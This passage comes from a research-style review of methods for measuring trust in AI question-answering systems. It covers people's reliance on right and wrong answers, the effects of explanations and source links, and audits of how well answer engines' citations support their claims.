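| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 | 0.5% |

Even the best score leaves unexplained about 88% of the variation in whether people changed their minds. The figures are approximate because this outcome has only two values, yes or no. Kopka and colleagues expected this result, since people also use what they already know and respond to their circumstances. They recommend that researchers measure behaviour alongside trust whenever they can.

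The new trust items did better than the older scale in this sample, but the intervals overlap so much that another sample of 146 people could easily reverse the order. People with a higher general propensity to trust technology also reported more trust in this advice, with a correlation of 0.53, but that propensity barely predicted whether they would follow it.

"Predicting" also overstates the result, because participants completed the scale after making their second choice. Those who had just followed the advice had some reason to say they trusted it. Asking before the decision would be a stronger test, although the questions might then influence the decision. The correlations do not show whether anyone's trust was justified, because a participant who changed to the AI's advice counted as relying on it whether the advice was good or bad. Separating the two cases requires behavioural measures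 designed for that purpose.

Trust scores seem far more predictive when researchers compare them with what people say they would do. In the first two studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, participants read a short description of an AI system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans, then rated their trust in it and their intention to follow its recommendations. Statistical models that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. But participants gave both ratings from 1 to 7, in one sitting, for a system they had never used, and this alone would make the ratings agree to some extent. The 6% figure for the same trust scale in the health study is probably a better guide to how users will behave.

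### Do the scales measure trust or perceived trustworthiness?

Schlicker and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the scale of Jian and colleagues mixes trust with other concepts. The item "The system has integrity" measures perceived trustworthiness, because it is a judgment of the system, while "I can trust the system" measures trust. "I am familiar with the system" measures neither, since a person can trust an unfamiliar system. Kopka and colleagues extend the criticism to most validated scales.

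Schlicker and colleagues also propose a model of how perceived trustworthiness leads to trust. A person's view of a system has three parts: signs that it is trustworthy, signs that it is not, and whatever remains uncertain. The person begins to trust the system once the favourable part is large enough, and people with a greater propensity to trust need less of it. Whether they act on that trust depends on the risks and benefits of the situation.

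Under this model, two patients may agree that a chatbot is usually right about drugs, but only one may be willing to depend on it. A scale with questions about accuracy would give them the same score. The model also helps explain why trust scores correlate weakly with behaviour, because no trust scale measures the further step between trust and action.

Researchers who study organisations already distinguish between judging someone capable and being willing to rely on them. Schlicker and colleagues cite a questionnaire in which employees judge whether top management is capable of doing its job, and separately say whether they would let top management have complete control over their future in the company. For a question-answering system, one item might be "Its answers about drug doses are usually right" and another "I would take the dose it gave me without checking".

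The seriousness of the criticism depends on the definition of trust. Schlicker and colleagues understand trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is clearly different from a belief about reliability. But the item "The system is reliable" comes fairly close to trust as Lee and See define it. The familiarity item does not fit either definition.

Kopka and colleagues agree with the criticism and suggest that it explains why their trust items were more closely related to behaviour than the older scale was. This is possible, but their items, unlike the older ones, also refer to the advice participants had just read, and the study cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The new scale also includes a judgment about trustworthiness, since one of its trust items is "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health".

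If users underestimate a system's accuracy, better information may help. If they judge its accuracy correctly but are unwilling to depend on it for a drug dose, they may be prudent, in which case a developer has no reason to change their minds.

### Shorter and newer scales

Twelve items are too many for tracking trust over a long conversation. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore introduced a three-item version of the scale, which covers only whether people are confident in the assistant, find it reliable and feel able to trust it. The researchers chose the items that performed best in their first two studies, then compared the short and full versions in two more, with 362 participants. Both versions distinguished between descriptions of accurate and inaccurate assistants, and between descriptions of fair and unfair ones.

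The short version has no distrust items, so a user who is confident but wary gets the same score as one who is confident and not wary. The four-item version of the health scale keeps two items for trust and two for distrust. Its trust items had the same correlation with behaviour as those of the full version (0.35).

In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) used the six-item Trust-in-LLMs Index to measure people's attitudes to language models in general, rather than to a particular system or answer. They surveyed 1,000 people in the US and based their main analysis on the 521 who had used a language model. They divided the items into "closeness", meant to be emotional, and "reliance", meant to be a reasoned judgment. The two factors correlated at 0.94, so separate scores add little. "Reliance" is also a confusing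 name because it refers here to questionnaire answers, not behaviour.

Some items are odd measures of trust. One is about spending plenty of time improving prompts, which a person might do because the first answers were poor. Another reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". A careful user who checks every answer could agree with it, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to the first half. During development they removed an item on whether language models work competently and without hallucinations, because it did not belong clearly to either group, but this is a significant omission for someone evaluating a question-answering system.

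Participants can also rate the answer instead of the system. Communication researchers often measure message credibility with five items, on which participants rate how believable, accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and complete a message is. Such a short scale is convenient when each participant reads several answers, but it measures perceived trustworthiness. An answer can seem complete and unbiased to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

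| Instrument | Items | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of Jian and colleagues | 12 | Trust and distrust in a system, with some perceived trustworthiness | 1,485 people; two factors fit better than one; correlation of 0.24 with following health advice |
| Its short form | 3 | Trust in a system, but not distrust | Two studies with written descriptions; predicts stated intentions |
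| Health-advice scale (Kopka and colleagues) | 10 | Trust and distrust in one piece of advice | 385 people; correlations of 0.35 and −0.19 with following it |
| Its short form | 4 | The same | The same 385 people; correlations of 0.35 and −0.14 |
| Trust-in-LLMs Index (De Duro and colleagues) | 6 | General attitude to language models | 521 users; two factors that almost coincide |
| Message credibility | 5 | How believable one answer seems | Comes from research on news and other media |
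| Single question | 1 | Whatever the respondent understands by "trust" | Easy to repeat; nobody can check its consistency with other items |

Jian and colleagues' scale, scored in two separate parts, is still a sensible default for most studies of a question-answering system because so many other studies have used it. The health scale is better for medical advice. A researcher who adapts its items to another subject, such as law, would have to test them again.

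### Asking a whole population one question

National surveys rarely have room for 12 items on one topic. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, uses single questions to ask about AI summaries, the short answers that search engines now place above their ordinary results. Many people see these summaries without choosing to use a question-answering system. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults saw them at least sometimes in August 2026, and 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may be noticing them more.

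*The AI Overview feature is quietly changing how millions of people use Google* (2025), a blog post on Pew's 2025 results, reports that only 6% of people completely trusted AI search summaries and 46% had little or no faith in them. The post loosely paraphrases the survey, which matters because more people may say that they trust something "a lot" than "completely". The post also says that 20% found the summaries very helpful and another 52% somewhat useful. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% found the summaries useful while having little or no trust in them. That would be reasonable for someone who uses a summary only to decide which link to open.

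The great advantage of such surveys is their sample. Pew maintains a nationally representative panel of randomly selected adults (Reed, 2026, *Methodology*), whereas most questionnaire studies use volunteers from paid online panels. A single question can therefore show how common an opinion is, how it differs between age groups, and, if the wording stays the same, how it changes over the years. Small changes in wording can make a large difference. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, a survey from February 2026, found that 60% said they ever read the summaries, compared with the 77% who came across them in August.

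A single question cannot show why people answered as they did. Someone may report "little or no trust" after catching several errors or after barely looking at a summary, and merged scores have the same ambiguity. Each answer also averages over every kind of search, from opening hours to symptoms. To find out whether a feature such as citations raises trust, researchers have to vary it in an experiment, as Li and Aral did with AI search.

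A questionnaire can't show whether people's trust is justified, even when it asks directly about errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. People can report only the errors they notice, and they may also count accurate news as wrong because they don't believe it. A fall in this figure could mean that chatbots had improved or that users had stopped checking for errors.

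## Measuring whether people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones

Researchers test whether people's trust is justified by giving them questions with known answers, controlling whether the system answers each one correctly, and recording which of its answers people adopt. Reliance is appropriate when people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Self-reports are a poor substitute for these records. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed its advice.

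### Counting accepted and rejected answers

Suppose people answer each of 100 yes-or-no questions, see the system's answer, and then give a final answer. The system is right on 70 of the questions.

| First answer | System's answer | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 | 10 | 6 |
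| Wrong | Wrong | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The group started with 56 right answers and finished with 68. The system helped them, but they would have done slightly better by accepting all of its answers. Researchers use several measures to describe what happened between the first and final answers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value here | Needs the first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the system's / all questions | 78/100 = 78% | No |
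| Switching | Changes to the system's answer / questions on which the first answer differed from it | 24/46 = 52% | Yes |
| Overreliance | Wrong system answers accepted / all wrong system answers | 20/30 = 67% | No |
| Underreliance | Right system answers rejected / all right system answers | 12/70 = 17% | No |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers changed to the system's right answer / questions with a wrong first answer and a right system answer | 18/30 = 60% | Yes |
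| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept against a wrong system answer / questions with a right first answer and a wrong system answer | 10/16 = 63% | Yes |

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the system, but not whether they should. An agreement rate of 78% would be too low if the system were always right and far too high if it were always wrong. The other four measures account for whether the system's answers are correct.

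*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with advice from AI. Thirteen measured overreliance (believing wrong answers) but only eight measured underreliance (rejecting right ones), so researchers know less about the harm underreliance does.

Definitions also vary. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance counts only the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides by all the questions on which people initially disagreed with the system. In the example, this gives 6/46, or 13%, instead of 67%. Anyone comparing overreliance across studies has to check what each study divided by.

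For answers that are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (system's answer − first answer).

The weight of advice is 0 if the user ignores the system and 1 if the user adopts its number. Someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 200 metres tall, reads that it is 330 metres and settles on 300 gives the advice a weight of 100/130, or 0.77. If the system had wrongly answered 460 metres and the same person had settled on 400, the weight would also be 0.77. Like agreement, the measure shows how far people follow the system, not whether they are right to. It is undefined when the first guess matches the system's answer.

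### Asking for the user's own answer first

In the example, people accepted 20 wrong answers from the system. They had already given 14 of those answers themselves, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one only six times. Researchers who record only final answers cannot distinguish these cases.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is how often users switch to the system's answer when theirs was wrong and the system's is right. RSR is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the system's is wrong. Both leave out questions on which the user and the system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system. The ideal is 100% on both, which is probably unattainable because some errors give users no clue that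 anything is wrong.

In their experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's verdict. The researchers selected reviews so that the system was right on half of them. For about half of the participants, the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a borderline statistically significant difference. RSR hardly changed (71.9% without and 69.5% with).

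The two rates show that people resisted bad advice fairly well but also rejected most of the good advice, and that highlighting helped a little with the good advice. Final accuracy, which was 53.9% and 56.3% for the two groups, does not show this pattern and, taken alone, would make the system look of little use to anyone.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but they also led to a lower RSR than giving no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with intervals of about 0% to 33% for the gain in RAIR and 1% to 25% for the loss in RSR. Still, researchers who averaged the two rates might have concluded that the examples made no difference.

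Asking people for their own answer first can change how they behave. *VArify* (2026) lists it among "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt people before they accept an AI system's recommendation. Using it to measure overreliance can therefore also reduce overreliance, so studies that do this may underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use. The procedure is also artificial, since people often ask a question because they have no answer of their own.

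Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer before showing them the system's advice, and four showed the advice immediately (some did both). Showing the advice immediately is closer to the way people use a chatbot, but researchers then can't measure switching, RAIR or RSR because they have no first answer to compare with the final one.

### An experiment with explanations and sources

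In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with an AI response shown alongside each question. Every question had two possible answers. For example, one asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). The responses were attributed to "Theta", an invented system that the researchers described as similar to ChatGPT. They had prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

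Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, with the questions assigned at random. Theta was therefore right half the time, but the participants did not know this and received no feedback. They could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves.

An "explanation" here was a paragraph of supporting details, such as population figures, rather than a reasoning trace or other account of how the model reached its answer.

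The researchers wanted questions that people would need help answering. They wrote 32, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly.

The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's and how confident they were in those answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What Theta showed | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Difference (points) | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
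|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 5.83 | 5.61 |

People who saw only an answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because of the choice of questions. Most people leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw anything, so a wrong response confirmed what they already thought. The figure of −11.0 is best read as a baseline for judging the other displays.

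Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, and the difference between these effects is statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which reversed most of the 10-point reduction.

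Confidence is a poor guide to these differences. When Theta was wrong, showing both an explanation and sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.61, but their accuracy only rose from 21.8% to 23.1%. Ratings of the responses were also a poor guide, and a developer who relied on them would overestimate how well explanations work. Without sources, participants rated how well explanations justified the answer at an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

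Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. Many participants evidently read closely enough to notice the contradictions, but fluent, consistent explanations gave them no such sign that the answer was wrong. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because it depends on three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways.

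Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source, and participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases in which Theta supplied any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The links probably helped, since 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it. But the people who opened links may already have been more careful or more doubtful, and even they accepted most of the wrong answers. Theta's links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every system's citations.

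### Which display leads to the most correct answers

The difference between the two agreement rates ranks the displays correctly only for a system that is right half the time. For any other system, the calculation has to include its accuracy. If the system is right on a share p of questions, and users agree with a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones, then on questions with two possible answers

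share of correct final answers = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

Using the agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured, this gives the following percentages of correct final answers.

| System accuracy | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 37.3 |
| 50% | 44.5 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| 75% | 55.9 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| 90% | 62.7 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 74.2 |

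Adding an explanation to the sources makes people accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If p is the share of the system's answers that are right, this increases the number of correct final answers when 6.5p is greater than 8.7(1 − p), or when p is above 8.7/15.2, about 57%. By the same calculation, an explanation alone beats sources alone only if the system is right more than about 75% of the time. Sources alone always beat the bare answer, and sources with an explanation always beat an explanation alone. By this count, sources alone are the best choice if the system is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation are best if it is more accurate than that.

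Showing sources alone is sometimes better than showing them with an answer, and the better choice can vary within the same system. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, so sources alone would be better. For questions about capital cities, it would make sense to show both the answer and its sources.

The 57% figure assumes, among other things, that users do not adapt to the system's accuracy. Participants had no way of learning how often Theta was right, whereas people who use a system every day gradually find out. In the last row of the table, where the system is right 90% of the time, even the best display leads to only 74% correct answers, so users would do far better to accept everything. Accepting everything beats all four displays once the system's accuracy exceeds about 54%. Users who realised this would accept more right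 answers and more wrong ones, and the agreement rates in the calculation would no longer apply.

The choice of questions also matters, because most people got these ones wrong without help. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT itself to answer a more ordinary mixture of questions. They accepted 33 of the 34 answers that were right at first, and 9 of the 13 that were wrong. If people already accept nearly all the right answers, explanations can add little benefit, so the break-even point rises unless explanations also do less harm.

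The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a question about a drug, the break-even point between sources alone and both together rises from 57% to 87%.

Each agreement rate comes from only 308 answers. If those answers are treated as independent, the 57% threshold has a standard error of about 16 points, so the true value could easily be 45% or 70%. The general pattern, that explanations help in accurate systems and do harm in inaccurate ones, is more reliable than the exact threshold.

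### Convincing wrong explanations in fact-checking

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in use today. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible, and half the claims were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, with 16 people in each group.

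The model's explanations supported the correct verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy on those claims and on the remaining 22%.

| Help | Correct judgments where the model's explanation was right | Correct judgments where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Model's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
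| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Averaged over all the claims, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. These averages obscure the cases where the model was wrong, in which people were less accurate with its explanations than with no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic.

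By the same break-even calculation, explanations beat passages in this study if the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and passages with an explanation beat passages alone above about 58%. These thresholds are close to the 75% and 57% from the later experiment, though with 16 people in each group, the closeness is partly luck. The passages in this study also came without a verdict from the model, whereas Theta always gave an answer. Still, in both studies, which used different tasks and models, an explanation helps only when the system is fairly accurate.

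Si and colleagues included the arguments for and against each claim to reduce overreliance. The arguments reduced it, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong. However, accuracy fell from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right, because people had to decide which argument was better, and the model could generate persuasive arguments for false claims. For example, its argument for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre included the error that he ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth. Overall, the arguments were no more useful than the passages.

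### Measures to reduce overreliance

The most direct way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer. Cognitive forcing functions do this, for example by delaying the answer, asking for the user's own judgment first, or prompting the user to consider risks and alternatives. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that these functions have reduced overreliance but have often lowered usability and satisfaction. A developer who chose designs by their SUS scores would therefore tend to reject them.

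Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, second opinions and explanations in the form of a logical argument among the measures that improved reliance. They found no effect from explanations based on examples or on features of the case, or from showing the AI's uncertainty. Each finding rests on one to three studies, mostly of classification tasks such as recognising birds or judging loan applications, so the findings are only a rough guide to question answering.

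According to Raees and Papangelis, people rely less on wrong advice when a correct answer is worth more to them, because they are more willing to make the effort to check it. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct judgment. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount whatever they answered, so their participants may have accepted Theta's answers more readily than people with something at stake would.

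An intervention can also appear to improve reliance without helping people recognise errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. Participants correctly overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The overall rate can rise simply because people accept more advice, as long as most of it is right. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, as this study did, prevents readers from mistaking such a rise for better recognition of errors.

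If explanations mainly make people accept more answers, it may be better to show them only to users who accept too few. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low will reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance. A system would first have to estimate that trust. The user may also be doubtful because the answer is wrong, and a persuasive explanation would then do harm.

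Interventions that reduce reliance in general have the opposite problem. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant when its description presented it as having values. An advantage over cognitive forcing is that this doesn't interrupt the user. But lower reliance is an improvement only if people reject more of the bad suggestions than of the good ones, and writing tasks rarely have a correct answer to check against. Researchers testing the same idea in question answering would need to report both overreliance and underreliance.

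Experiments on disclaimers, highlighting, expressions of uncertainty and sources are hard to compare because researchers record different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates such experiments, and their outcomes include the accuracy of a decision to buy a car, self-reported reliance, and whether users copied or corrected the model's text. A disclaimer may lower self-reported reliance without stopping anyone from accepting a wrong answer.

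Most measures in this literature also assume that an answer is right or wrong as a whole. But a chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs long with one false date, which a user may copy or leave out. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) deals with this by measuring how much planted misinformation ends up in a user's finished work. It identifies five patterns of behaviour that correspond to different levels of overreliance, as a first step towards detecting overreliance during a conversation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring overreliance should become central to how developers study and deploy language models. Behavioural patterns could be especially useful after a system's release, when developers seldom know which of its answers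 are wrong and so cannot calculate overreliance directly.

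## Measuring whether cited sources support the answer, and what users do with them

A citation lets users check an answer when they don't already know whether it is right. It can help only if the cited page supports the answer and the user looks at the page. Evaluators can compare answers with their sources without involving users, but they need experiments or click records to learn what users do with the links.

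### Citation recall and citation precision

Answer engines are question-answering systems that search the web and write an answer with links to the pages they found. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures for checking those links. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. The example below is an answer about Apollo 11 with five statements and six citations, which link to pages A to F.

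| Statement | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon | A | A confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| He and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969 | B, C | B names both men, C gives the date | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit | D | D confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| They brought back 21.5 kg of rock and soil | E, F | Neither mentions the samples | No | 0 of 2 |
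| The mission lasted eight days | None | | No | |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Liu and colleagues combine them with the F1 formula, which evaluators also use for word overlap. The F1 score here is 63%.

Pages B and C both count because together they support the whole statement, although neither does alone. In other cases, a page that gives only partial support does not count, so precision would still be 67% if page E mentioned the samples but not their weight.

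An engine could raise its recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence, but most of those citations would be irrelevant and its precision would fall. It could reach high precision by citing a source only for its safest statement, but its recall would then be low. Evaluators should therefore report both.

Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. All five statements in the example are true, including the two without support, while an answer that accurately repeats a false page would score perfectly. Some audits therefore examine the sources themselves. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines, and a detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-generated pages are not necessarily wrong, but a user may take them for independent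 human accounts. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) adds that if source quality and support turn out to be largely unrelated, choosing better sources will not fix unsupported claims.

Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same rules. Liu and colleagues expect a citation for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs a model grader to exempt sentences that summarise claims already cited, and to accept a citation if it supports some key points of a statement. Under this second rule, if page E mentioned the samples but not their weight, the citation to it would count and precision would be 83%.

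The measured support rate also depends on the unit being scored. Liu and colleagues score whole sentences, whereas many newer audits split sentences into single claims. If 67% of claims are supported and each sentence contains two unrelated claims, only about 45% of sentences are fully supported (0.67 × 0.67).

### Checking citations with a model

Liu and colleagues used 34 human annotators. Most later audits use a language model as the judge because the number of comparisons grows quickly. To also find out which sources the engine should have cited, an evaluator has to check every statement against every source, which means 100 pairs for an answer with 20 statements and five sources.

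In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Venkit, Laban and colleagues describe a typical procedure. A script submits the question through the engine's website and saves the answer and its links. A model splits the answer into statements and discards those that do not address the question, such as "That's a great question!" Another program downloads the text of each source, and the model decides whether each source supports each statement. The researchers calculate the scores by comparing these decisions with the citations in the answer. They left out the pages that would not load, about 15% of the total.

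The audit used GPT-4o to make around 80,000 decisions about support. To check the model's labels, the researchers had people label 100 pairs by hand. The correlation between the model's labels and the human ones was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. If the model and the people each marked half the pairs as supported, that correlation would mean they disagreed on 19% of them.

Errors at that rate distort the scores in a predictable way. If the judge rejects a share a of the citations that do support their statements, and accepts a share b of those that do not, a true precision of P will appear as

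measured precision = P × (1 − a) + (1 − P) × b.

With a and b both at 19%, an engine with perfect citations would score only 81%, and a true difference of 10 points between two engines would shrink to about 6. The ranking would not change as long as the judge had the same error rates for every engine. An evaluator who knows a and b can use the formula to recover the true score, but cannot work out a and b from a correlation alone. Reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects citations is therefore more useful than reporting only a correlation.

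According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small models that specialise in checking whether sources support an answer match large models as judges at a fraction of the cost. Whichever judge evaluators choose, they need to check a sample of its decisions by hand, because its error rate may change with the subject and the length of the sources.

### Audits of answer engines

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). Annotators' ratings of how useful the answers seemed had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision. A correlation this strong presumably comes from comparing the four engines' averages, so it describes only these four products. Liu and colleagues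 suggest that some engines copied closely from their sources. Copied sentences are easy to support with a citation but often do not quite address the question.

Venkit and colleagues began their 2024 audit by watching 21 people, nearly all researchers or industry experts, ask questions from their own fields and questions about public debates. Each person used Google and one of three answer engines (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat) while thinking aloud. From the recordings, the researchers identified 16 kinds of failure in the answers, citations, sources and interface. All 21 participants noticed citations to pages that did not support the statement. Eighteen complained of claims with no citation, 13 of sources that the engine listed but never used, and 12 of several links that led to the same content. Fourteen found that checking an answer took extra work, and some said they would have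 been better off going straight to the websites.

The study recruited experts because people who did not know the subject would not notice most of these failures. The counts show that the failures are easy to find, but not how common they are, because a participant who saw a problem once counts the same as one who saw it in every answer.

To measure how often some of the failures occurred, the researchers defined eight automatic scores and applied them to the engines' answers to 303 questions, mostly taken from the sessions. About two thirds of the citations from YouChat and Bing Copilot supported the statements they were attached to, compared with less than half of Perplexity's. Between a quarter and a third of relevant statements had no support in any source the engine listed. The engines also often cited a page that did not support the statement when another page on their list did.

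In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in August 2025 and added "deep research" modes, which search for longer and write a report. Their "citation accuracy" is the same as citation precision. The last column of the table counts a statement as supported if any listed source supports it, even if the engine didn't cite that source in the right place, so it is not the opposite of recall.

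| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Some of these figures may be wrong. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of the citations are accurate, a typical report has three or four accurate ones, but the last column implies an average of less than one relevant statement with any support. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations accompany statements that the judge considered irrelevant, which seems unlikely. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three other measures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error, and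 the paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. The audit is reasonable evidence that products differed widely and that longer reports were not necessarily better supported, but it is weak evidence for any single percentage.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of Google's AI summaries that the AI company Oumi did for the *New York Times*. In early 2026, Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA and analysed 1,609 summaries. The answer was correct in 91% of them, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67% were supported.

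The gap between 67% and 39% arises mostly because the lower figure counts only summaries in which every claim had support. The summaries averaged three claims each, and if each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, only about 30% of summaries would be fully supported. This kind of score will always penalise longer answers. Support was only loosely related to correctness. Roughly half the claims in incorrect summaries had support, compared with about two thirds in correct ones.

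Several of Oumi's choices affect the result. Its judge, one of the company's own models, compared each claim with the passage that Google's link pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page did not count. People checked the judge on only 25 accurate summaries and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. A typical summary has three claims, so this amounts to perhaps two mistakes, too few to estimate an error rate well. Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and contains wrong reference answers. Oumi also sells tools for building such judges.

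For 158 of the questions, Oumi could compare the summaries with ones that an older version of Gemini had produced a few months earlier. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, but it shows why evaluators cannot infer citation quality from accuracy.

Other audits have found better support for claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported. This is a third of Oumi's rate, but the two audits used different judges and retrieved the sources differently. For the same reason, the change from 51.5% of sentences supported in 2023 to 67% of claims in 2026 doesn't establish a trend. If sentences contain two claims on average, the later result could even be worse. Tracking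 progress would require asking successive products the same questions and scoring their answers with the same judge.

### How often people look at the sources

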